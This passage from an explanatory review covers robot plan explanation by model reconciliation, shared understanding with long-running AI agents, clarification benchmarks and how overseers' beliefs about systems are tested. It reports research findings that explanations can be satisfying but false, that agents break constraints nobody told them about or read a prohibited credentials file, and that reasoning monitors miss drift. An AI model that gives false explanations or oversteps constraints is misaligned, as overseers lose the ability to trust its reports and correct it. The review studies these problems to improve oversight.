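2. Find the cheapest plan in it. If the robot's plan costs the same, stop, because the corrections made so far are the explanation.
3. Otherwise, make a new model for each correction that could come next, and add these models to a list.
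4. Take the model with the fewest corrections from the list and go back to step 2.

The program checks each correction on its own, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on, so no explanation is shorter than the first one it finds. To save time, it starts with corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the person would currently expect, because until the explanation is complete, at least one of the missing corrections must concern one of these plans.

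The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and removing facts that the person does not know to find the largest set that can safely stay unexplained. For Fetch, the program can leave out fact 1 or fact 2, but not both, and it can never leave out fact 3. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains those facts. In BlocksWorld, this cut the number of models to check from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

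Both searches are slow because every check requires solving a planning problem. In BlocksWorld, finding minimally complete explanations took between 12 seconds and about 2 minutes, and finding monotonic ones took 5 to 18 minutes. The time also grows quickly with the number of differences, and for one problem it rose from 18 seconds with 3 differences to almost two hours with 10. An approximate version replaces the full check with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works and whether each action helps a later one, but it cannot guarantee that the plan will look optimal.

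### Doing what the person expects

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that the person already expects. This is called explicable planning. The robot looks for a plan that reaches the goal in its own model and is close to optimal in the person's:

C(π, M<sub>H</sub>) ≈ C\*(M<sub>H</sub>)

A plan that matches the user's expectations may be inefficient, and sometimes none exists. The Fetch robot, for example, cannot leave its arm out just because its operator expects it to. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) therefore treats behaving as expected and explaining as complementary ways to reconcile the robot's model with the user's expectations.

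Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, show how a robot can balance the two by minimizing a combined cost:

total cost = α × (cost of the plan) + β × (cost of the explanation) + γ × (penalty if the plan still looks wrong)

The weights α, β and γ express how much each part matters. In their example, a robot has to cross a damaged building. Its commander, who is outside, wrongly believes that a passage on the best route is blocked and that a passage on another route is clear. Both of them know about a third route, where the robot would first have to clear some rubble. The robot has three reasonable options:

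- It can take the best route and correct both of the commander's mistakes.
- It can clear the rubble and explain only that the commander's preferred route is blocked.
- It can clear the rubble and explain nothing, which leaves the commander slightly puzzled.

If explanations are hard to send, perhaps because the radio link is poor, the third option scores best under the formula. But the formula leaves out a risk that matters for oversight. The commander still has a wrong map, and may send a rescuer into the blocked passage.

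### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in two studies of a simulated rescue, reported in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes through a building, they saw the true map, the route and a teammate's outdated map, and explained the route by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve people only had to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

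People can produce minimal explanations, but may not do so unless asked to be brief. The maps had few differences and participants had no time limit, so listing every difference was easy. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps that might be out of date, asked the robot for a route on each, and judged whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. On six of the maps, the robot always proposed its own best route. On the other six, it might propose the route the commander would expect, or a compromise. When the robot explained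 its best route, it gave a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random.

A large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. The routes show what the robot gave up to avoid explaining itself:

| Route | Average corrections in a minimal explanation | Average cost of the route to the robot |
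|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The one the commander expected | None | 16 |

The expected route took the robot almost three times as much effort as the best one. It reduced requests for explanations, but people still asked for one about a third of the time. Some participants asked far more readily than others, so a robot may need to learn how much explanation each person wants.

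These results show that people can use map corrections to judge a route, but not how much the corrections helped, because every group received them. The study was also an easy test of oversight because every route worked, the robot's map was always correct, and "the best route" was the right answer for most of the routes the robot explained. An experiment on oversight would need some routes that the commander should reject.

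The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) had people supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. The instructions left out some facts about the rover, such as its limited memory and the need to calibrate its camera. Participants had to flag questionable actions in a 30-step plan, into which the researchers had inserted two random actions.

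One group received a minimally complete explanation at the start and judged 80% of the actions correctly. Three other groups received the explanation in parts, each timed to make the next steps understandable. They scored 85–87% and generally reported less mental effort. Splitting the explanation at random lowered the score to 75%.

The researchers recruited 150 people but kept only the 94 responses that correctly identified the two random actions. The experiment is good evidence that well-timed explanations reduce false alarms, but because of this exclusion it cannot show whether they help people catch real errors.

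### When the robot does not know the person's model

The original method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. In practice, the robot has to estimate those beliefs from the person's behavior or answers, and the estimate will be uncertain.

If the robot is unsure about k facts in the person's model, there are 2<sup>k</sup> possible models. In one example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot is unsure about four facts, which gives 16 models. It can look for a single explanation that works in all of them, and it has to check only the two extremes:

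- The most permissive model leaves out every doubtful precondition and includes every doubtful benefit, so rival plans are as cheap as they could be.
- The most restrictive model does the opposite, so the robot's plan is as hard to carry out as it could be.

If the robot's plan is optimal in the first model and works in the second, it is optimal in all 16. The same method can produce one explanation for several people who believe different things.

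The drawback is that the explanation may include facts the person already knows. The robot can avoid this by asking what they know. For example, if the commander already knows that a certain passage has collapsed, there may be nothing left to explain.

A robot can also explain its plan without an explicit model of the person. It collects people's judgments about which steps make sense after they have heard various facts, and learns to predict those judgments. It then chooses the set of facts that is easiest to communicate and should make every step understandable. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that a system trained this way may give explanations that people find satisfying rather than true ones. They also cite work showing that a robot can use model reconciliation to produce false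 explanations if its designers drop the rule that corrections must agree with its own model.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a much simpler estimate of what a person expects, for robots that plan from explicit beliefs and goals. The robot assumes that a person expects an action if it follows from an order, usually goes with the previous action, or has come after that action in the past. It explains only unexpected actions. For instance, if the robot heads for the dishwasher and the person wouldn't expect it to, it explains that the door is closed and that it is going to open it.

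A robot can also learn the person's model through conversation. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) gives an example in which block a sits on block b and the goal is to have b on a. The robot plans to take a off b, put a down, pick up b and stack it on a. The person proposes a single step, stacking b on a. The robot replies that it must be holding b first. The person adds a step to pick up b, and the robot replies that nothing may be on top of b when it is picked up. The person then agrees with the robot's plan.

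Agreement does not mean that the models match. In this example, the person still doesn't know that the robot can take one block off another only if the first is actually on the second. Neither side can notice the difference until another task exposes it. Ho and Tran also assume that both sides are honest, understand each other perfectly and use the same terms. Their system uses a program in place of a person.

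### When the person cannot find the best plan

Even a person with a perfect model may not see that a plan is optimal. In the rescue study, commanders often asked for an explanation of a route that was already the best one on their own map, so more corrections to it would not have helped them.

One answer is to let people ask about a particular alternative, such as "Why not take the north corridor?" The robot then only has to show that its plan is at least as good. It can also simplify the problem by leaving out details that don't affect the comparison, or work through an example in which the alternative is worse. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are based on intuitions about what makes a problem easier for a computer, and that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how much reasoning a person can do.

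Sometimes the person needs to know why there is no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applied model reconciliation to this question for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, such as self-driving cars. The program looks for a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but could if any one were dropped. It then tells the person the causes missing from their model. In such systems, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, so a planner's failure to find one does not prove that the task is impossible.

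### When the robot is wrong

In the original method, every correction moves the person toward the robot's model. This works for Fetch, because its designers know why it has to tuck in its arm, but it is dangerous if the robot has misread its surroundings. Suppose a rescue robot's sensor falsely detects a blocked passage, and the robot explains its detour by telling the commander that the passage is blocked. The commander, whose map was correct, adopts the robot's error, so the detour now looks optimal and their representations are compatible but wrong.

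Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, use a language model to help correct both the person's model and the robot's. They assume that neither side starts with all the relevant facts, and aim to bring each side's expectations of the other closer to what the other does. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks for a reason when the person does something unexpected. The language model then works out which side lacks which fact. If the person lacks a fact, the robot explains it and asks the person to restate it, which is better evidence of understanding than simple agreement.

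Moorman and colleagues proposed to test this with people and a robot preparing a dinner party, but reported no results. In the proposed test, the people and the robot each have true but incomplete information, so it would not show what happens when they contradict each other.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, deal with contradictions directly. They built their system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm, which helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model matches the request with the robot's lists of objects and actions, and finds which of five situations applies:

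- The robot does not know that kind of object, such as a pineapple.
- It knows the object but does not currently see one, such as a purple mug.
- It has not learned the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It knows the action but believes that a precondition is missing, such as holding a container before pouring.
- There is no difference, and the robot can do what the user asked.

If the robot refuses a task because it believes the microwave is closed, the user can object, "But the microwave is open!", and the system changes the robot's belief. If the robot has missed an object, the system then searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The user cannot teach the robot new actions or kinds of object this way, because that usually takes an expert.

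The language model only interprets the user's words. This is an advantage, because the explanation comes from the facts the robot plans with and is less likely to be a plausible invention. The system's weakness is that it accepts the user's word when the user and the robot disagree about a precondition, so a user who is wrong about whether the microwave is open will pass the mistake on to the robot. When the disagreement is about something that could cause harm, it would be safer for the robot to look again before it corrects the user or updates its own model.

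An AI agent based on a language model has no such list of facts. For systems that learn their own representations, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest asking people to name the concepts they use and training classifiers to recognize those concepts. A program can then look for preconditions and action costs, expressed in those concepts, that explain the system's choices. It can also estimate how likely each one is to be true. An overseer should see that estimate with the explanation, because the proposed correction may be wrong even if it makes the plan look sensible.

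## Keeping shared understanding current in long work with AI agents

A good explanation gives an overseer and an agent a shared understanding of one plan at one moment, but that understanding can go out of date. Suppose the research leader tells the correspondence agent in March to keep mornings free for a grant application. The leader submits the application in April, but the instruction stays in the agent's files, and in June the agent is still refusing students who ask for a morning meeting. This happens even though the leader and the agent understood each other in March and neither has misread the instruction since.

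Such failures can spread further with AI agents because an agent may work unsupervised for hours, so an outdated instruction can shape many actions before anyone notices. The developer may also replace the underlying model, and what the leader has learned about the agent's strengths may no longer be true. Wang and colleagues found that studies of human-agent teams concentrate on assigning roles and coordinating tasks, and seldom follow how a team develops over a long period.

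### Coordination continuity

Lindley and colleagues, who did most of their research in 2026, define *coordination continuity* as the extent to which people and agents sustain a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. Their main distinction is between a record and its status, meaning whether anyone should still act on it. An agent can retrieve records of goals, plans and roles months later, but the files rarely show whether they still apply.

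The table applies the kinds of status they describe to the correspondence agent.

| Status | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current or historical | Whether the record is a sound basis for action now | The instruction about mornings became historical when the application went in |
| Upheld or superseded | Whether it survived as the work developed | The leader has since accepted several morning meetings by hand |
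| Accepted or opposed | How far the people involved endorse it | A co-supervisor thinks students should come first |
| Fit for role | Whether a person or agent still suits the job | The agent's settings assume last term's timetable |

People can disagree about status, so Lindley and colleagues warn against treating it as an objective label. A system that marks a goal "current" may be favoring one team member's view over another's.

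The framework also needs ways to reveal or change a record's status, such as asking for confirmation, showing which sources an agent is using, or writing down the reason for a decision. These are used in the framework's cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. The leader and the agent build a basis for action in March and act on it. Their interpretations drift apart after the application is submitted, and they rebuild that basis when one of them raises the subject.

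Not all drift needs repair. Lindley and colleagues would focus repair on "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Sending the whole department a new policy on meetings is such a moment, but refusing one meeting hardly qualifies.

They developed the framework partly from three cases:

- A small scientific team kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a shared repository. Before writing an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, and one question drew three different answers from three people. But much of the discussion that settled such differences never reached the agent. When team members passed on analyses that an agent had written, they often conveyed what it had done but not why.
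- A machine-learning research team realigned at regular meetings. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective while holding slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. Agents increased the amount of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.
- The authors' own team stored its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where agents could read them. The agents consulted the goal files first, but those often stayed the same while the team's thinking moved on in meetings.

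Lindley and colleagues present the cases as illustrations and have not yet tested whether the framework helps on a new project. The two outside teams were small, the third case is a study of themselves, and AI helped with the analysis. The cases make drift look common in this kind of work, but they don't measure how much it harmed the work or whether rebuilding shared understanding at consequential moments would have reduced that harm.

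### Do language models check that they have understood?

Rebuilding shared understanding is easier if the agent notices a doubt and raises it. Early chatbots rarely did. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next turn at each point in real conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion. They counted three acts people use to establish common ground: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person said. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain one. It mostly presumed that common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences between answers also reduced these acts.

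*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in logs of real use, where users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. In a third dataset, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of turns, which weakens the comparison. A clearer difference is that models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistant. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of logs, the chance that a user would have to correct or rephrase something was 12% at first, but 30% if the user had just done so.

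The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which required the model to ask a question before answering. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always answered directly when no question was needed, but when one was needed, they asked the appropriate kind only 2% of the time. This failure was partly due to prompting, since a small Llama model reached 54% when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask.

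Newer agents still ask too little. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 computer tasks with some of the information removed or blurred. They ran each model in four harnesses, which are the software that manages a model's context and tools. The table shows results averaged over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

| What the agent was told | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
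|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No details of sources or inputs | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most worrying for an overseer, because an agent that lacks a constraint finishes the job and the result looks fine, whereas an agent that lacks a goal usually gets stuck and somebody notices. Nobody had told the agents about the missing constraints, but the agents seldom asked whether there were any. Across all the incomplete versions, they asked for information in roughly 9–11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth, so the surrounding software affects how often an agent asks.

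Asking more is not always better, since an agent could bury its overseer in questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) therefore scores both the share of an agent's questions that were useful (precision) and the share of real obstacles it asked about (recall):

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 20 questions to uncover all four obstacles has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 0.33. The obstacles in this test appear only once work is under way, as they often do in practice. Leading coding agents were bad at judging when to ask. Some were confident but wrong, while others detected their uncertainty and made the mistake anyway. Training a mid-sized model on a version of this score improved its questions and its task success, including on kinds of task it had not trained on.

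An agent also has to act on the answer it gets. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 models sometimes acknowledged a correction without changing course. The gap between acknowledging and acting was small overall but most visible in coding, where later work builds on early assumptions. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), when two models each saw part of a scene, they repaired misunderstandings far less than two people did. The people were right 95% of the time, compared with an average of about 50% for the models, and used fewer words.

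In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), forty people each solved a series of puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw the target pattern and the other placed the pieces. Human pairs in older studies developed a shared shorthand and made fewer mistakes with practice. The pairs with GPT-4.1 did not improve from one puzzle to the next, and the number of phrases that both partners used for the pieces fell. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, but the study's design tests whether understanding accumulates, which single-request benchmarks do not.

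### What written specifications can do

If agents don't reliably ask, people can write down what an agent should know. Programmers already do this with context files, which a coding agent reads before it starts. The files typically describe how a project's code is organized, which tools to use and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without context files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 on another. Files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness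 in 288 runs, though the study could rule out only effects larger than about 10–15 points.

The agents paid attention to the files. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing software packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. But the agents could find the relevant code by looking, and descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find it sooner. Khatri's agents failed mainly because they designed or connected the code badly, which no description of the project would have fixed.

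Written requirements can still matter enormously. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from paid freelance software jobs and gave agents only an incomplete request. They tested two of their nine models under three conditions:

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Could question the client before starting | 49% | 39% |
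| Received the full requirements | 75% | 71% |

The two sets of results are consistent. In one of their two sets of tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten every description to be detailed and precise, so the context files had little to add. In the freelance jobs, only the client knew the missing information. A specification is therefore most useful for what an agent cannot discover for itself, such as what the client wants, what the agent must not touch and why the team rejected an obvious alternative. The AM-Bench results suggest putting constraints first, since agents rarely ask about them.

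*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly concludes that a permanent file should be kept only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though a short command that prevents a known failure may well meet that test. Another reason to keep such files short is that an agent that follows its instructions will also follow outdated ones, and somebody has to check every line to keep them current.

### When a better model makes the team worse

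An overseer's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to the hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she accepts the mistakes.

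To detect such changes, Bansal and colleagues compare the two versions on the same cases:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

This measure compares two machines, unlike the one for a driver and a car. It is a proxy for the expectations of people who learned from the first machine.

The numbers in this version of the doctor's case are invented. The old model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, all younger people with a rare condition. The doctor has learned to judge those patients herself, and we assume she always gets them right. She accepts the model's prediction for everyone else.

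| | Model's errors | Errors that reach patients | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50, all with the rare condition | 0 | – |
| Update A | 20, all elderly | 20 | 930 ÷ 950 = 0.98 |
| Update B | 20, all with the rare condition | 0 | 950 ÷ 950 = 1 |

The two updates are equally accurate, but update A makes the team worse than before. Its score of 0.98 can also mislead, because an average doesn't show where the new errors fall. If 100 of the patients are elderly, the score for that group alone is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. Developers should therefore report compatibility for each group of cases that users are likely to treat differently.

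Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with the defective-object task from their study of error boundaries. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI system, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gained nothing for working out the answer themselves. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better than with the old system if the update only removed errors, but worse if it introduced errors in new places, because they then had to relearn when to trust the system.

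Ordinary retraining does not protect users from this. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were all more accurate overall, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few developers would deploy a model trained on 200 examples, so real updates may be less disruptive. Penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases the old one got right improved compatibility, with little loss of accuracy for small improvements and more for larger ones. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and far more for some users.

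An AI agent's work is harder to score because many tasks have no single right answer. A developer can still keep a set of past tasks, run them on the old and new versions, and tell overseers which ones only the old version completed. A change of harness needs the same check. In AM-Bench, switching from one harness to another raised one model's average success on the incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1.

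### Choosing when to check

People can correct a mismatch before an agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. The evidence is strongest for planning together at the start, because this led to large gains in SWE-Clar. The client in those tests was an AI program that knew all the requirements, and another program checked its replies, so real clients would probably help less.

Agents can also misunderstand what they are told. Depending on the model, they later gave wrong answers about 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Asking an agent to explain the requirements before it starts is an easy way to find some of these errors. Code for a requirement passed its tests 86–91% of the time when the agent had explained that requirement correctly, but only 34–68% of the time when the explanation was wrong.

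*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that people who have answered an agent's questions may feel better understood and so check its work less, even if errors remain. This is not yet a finding, but it would be easy to test.

Early planning also misses requirements that emerge later. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Checkpoints during the work can catch these later requirements, but agents are poor judges of when to stop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions for managing live computer systems and found that when the target was unclear, they often acted on the wrong one. Signs of how much damage an action could do had little effect on their behavior.

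It is safer for the surrounding software to force a stop before certain actions, whether or not the agent is in doubt. Lindley and colleagues suggest looking for actions that are hard to reverse, hand responsibility to someone else or commit the team to one interpretation. Nobody has yet tested checkpoints placed this way. In the puzzle study, pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the other's board, which suggests that an overseer at a checkpoint should see the work itself and not only the agent's account of it.

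Continuous monitoring can cover the time between checkpoints. A second model that reads an agent's written reasoning can catch a good deal of cheating, but it can miss drift, because an agent that faithfully carries out a superseded goal has nothing suspicious in its reasoning. To catch drift, the monitor would have to compare the agent's goal with later decisions, which it can do only if someone has recorded those decisions.

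People reviewing finished work have to check what the agent did as well as what it produced. In one AM-Bench task, an agent that set a directory's permissions correctly could still fail for having read a prohibited credentials file along the way. A reviewer who looked only at the final permissions would approve the work. The volume of work also makes review harder, as the machine-learning team found, so reviewers will have to choose which actions to examine closely.

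The evidence for handoff notes is the weakest because it comes mainly from the scientific team's difficulties. A useful note would explain the main choices and state what remains uncertain, who still has to verify the result, and which goals the work relied on. For the correspondence agent, one extra line in March might have been enough: "Keep mornings free until the application is in, then ask again."

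## Testing what overseers believe about the system

Checkpoints and handoff notes are most useful to an overseer who knows roughly what the agent is likely to get wrong. An organization can test whether its overseers know this before it relies on them:

1. Choose the questions. They should come from the decisions the overseer has to make, like those in Jonker and colleagues' definition of a shared model, and some should concern situations in which the system fails.
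2. Establish the true answers by running the system. Manuals can be wrong, as one autopilot's was about altitude capture.
3. Have each overseer answer alone and state how confident they are.
4. Score the answers against the system's behavior, then separately compare the overseers with one another.

Beginners' mistakes are a good source of questions. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) includes a quiz of 12 true-or-false statements about a programming task, based on pilot participants' correct and incorrect beliefs. Testers can also predict where most people will guess wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 human guesses about what a model can do and found them consistent enough for a program to predict.

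A simple scoring scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. An overseer who knows she doesn't know something can check it, so she is safer than one who is confidently wrong.

### Agreement without accuracy

If two overseers answer the same yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US owners of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. When the driver steered within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept centering the car, while Tesla's and GM's stopped. Most owners of all four makes thought their systems kept centering. A test given only to Nissan owners would have suggested that most of them understood their cars, when they may just have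 made the same assumption as most other owners.

Their beliefs about hands-free driving were no closer to the designs:

| Make | Did the system allow extended hands-free driving? | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No | 45% |
| Nissan | No | 38% |
| Ford | Yes, on some roads | 47% |
| GM | Yes, on some roads | 34% |

These figures may overstate how well owners in general understand the system, because Mueller and colleagues excluded 1,491 people who could not find basic information in a picture of the car's display.

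Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 people about who controls speed, distance and steering after a driver intervenes. For partial automation, 77% thought the driver has to steer after pressing the brake. But the functions that braking switches off vary between makes and models, so a driver who changes cars can hold a belief that was correct for the old car but is false for the new one.

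### A high score can mean nothing

Suppose a system fails in 5% of cases. An overseer who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about when the system fails. A tester can expose this by using equal numbers of failures and successes. On a test with 10 of each, this overseer gets 10 of the 20 cases right, while a second overseer who foresees 7 of the failures and raises 2 false alarms gets 15 right.

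| | Always predicts success | Foresees some failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures foreseen | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Score on the balanced test | 50% | 75% |
| Expected score in normal use | 95% | 79.5% |

The last figure is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 80%. In normal use, the overseer with real knowledge scores lower, so testers should report failures foreseen and false alarms separately instead of relying on overall accuracy.

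The second overseer's result is unlikely to be luck. Someone who labeled nine of the 20 cases as failures at random would do this well only about 3.5% of the time. But ten failures are too few to measure her ability precisely, and her true rate of identifying failures could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

In 1,000 ordinary cases, she would correctly predict 35 failures but also raise 190 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a check takes a few seconds, but not if each check stops a production line.

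### Predicting what the system will do

The most direct test is to ask overseers to predict what the system will do, because they need a mental model of it mainly to anticipate its behavior. People find such predictions hard with language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites work by Carlini in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed.

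In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The participants then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When the second question changed an assumption in the first, participants were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

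Having a language model take the test in people's place would be cheaper. In the same study, though, language models gained about 15 to 30 percentage points on average from explanations, far more than people did, and their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) suggests that a language model can also pass such a test by working out the correct answer and assuming that the system will give it. A knowledgeable person can do the same, which is another reason to include plenty of questions that the system gets wrong.

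People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) describes tests of a real car that reliably stopped for a cyclist, so anyone would have predicted the next stop. But the car's planning software had no input for cyclists and planned paths that would have hit them. The car stopped only because a backup system braked in time. The driver became more cautious after noticing that the cyclist hardly showed up on a display of what the planner had recognized.

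To catch such cases, Kenny and colleagues also used a "nearest-neighbour" task, in which people choose the explanation closest to what they believe. They showed recordings of three surprising events to 9 experts and 30 other people. After seeing the planner's display, 8 of the experts and 27 of the others had more accurate beliefs about why the car had acted as it did. People who improved more on this task also improved more in their predictions. However, the researchers had picked events that misled the original driver, so most participants had plenty of room to improve.

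### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, tests what people know in the middle of a task. The tester freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks three kinds of question:

- perception, such as "Is there a vehicle in the left lane?";
- comprehension, such as "Why is the car slowing down?";
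- projection, such as "What will the car do if that vehicle pulls in?"

The tester then compares the answers with the recorded state of the simulation. For an overseer, the questions should include who has control.

Kenny and colleagues used the technique with 100 people, who watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Half saw what the planner had recognized, and the other half saw only information about the car's motion. In surprising situations, the first group scored higher by 1.29 standard deviations on perception, 1.00 on comprehension and 0.61 on projection. The gain was smallest on projection, which matters most to someone who may have to take over. In unsurprising situations, the planner's information made no significant difference.

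SAGAT is impractical on a real road, and pausing the task to ask questions can change how people do the rest of it. It also tests memory, so it can penalize a driver who would normally glance at the display. It covers only the situations in the simulation, so a driver could get a perfect score without encountering roadworks that the car cannot handle.

### Concept maps and Pathfinder networks

Other methods examine how a person connects ideas. In a concept map, an overseer writes down ideas such as "heavy rain", "blocked camera" and "request to take over", then draws labeled arrows between them. The arrows can show that she thinks rain affects only the brakes. But people draw maps in different ways, so someone has to judge whether two maps mean the same thing.

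Pathfinder, the program that turned the Singapore soldiers' ratings into networks, makes the comparison more mechanical. It treats the rating of each pair of ideas as a distance, and removes the direct link between two ideas if a route through other ideas is shorter. For example, if the distance is 1 from rain to camera, 1 from camera to takeover request, and 3 from rain to takeover request, the program removes the link from rain to takeover request because the route through camera is shorter. The tester can then compare the overseer's network with an engineer's.

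The network does not show what a link means, so an overseer who thinks a takeover request causes the camera to fail could produce the same network as one who knows that the camera failure causes the request. The number of ratings needed also grows quickly, from 45 for 10 ideas to 190 for 20. Neither method shows whether someone can use the knowledge in time, as with the pilots who could describe the autothrottle but could not apply what they knew to an aborted takeoff.

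### Interviews, rating scales and takeovers

Interviews can uncover beliefs that no tester thought to ask about. Salehi (2025) interviewed people about Tesla's Autopilot and found that their early mental models mostly matched the system but were weak on its limits in city driving. Interviews are slow to analyze, though, and people may make up a theory on the spot because the interviewer wants one. They work best early, as a way to find questions for a larger test.

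Rating scales are quick but don't test what overseers believe about the system. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) includes the item "Adjusting driving speed was easy for me." A driver could honestly agree after slowing down for the wrong reason. George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control even when they have little ability to affect what happens. The researchers also warn that their questions did not test whether the driver's mental model matched the automation.

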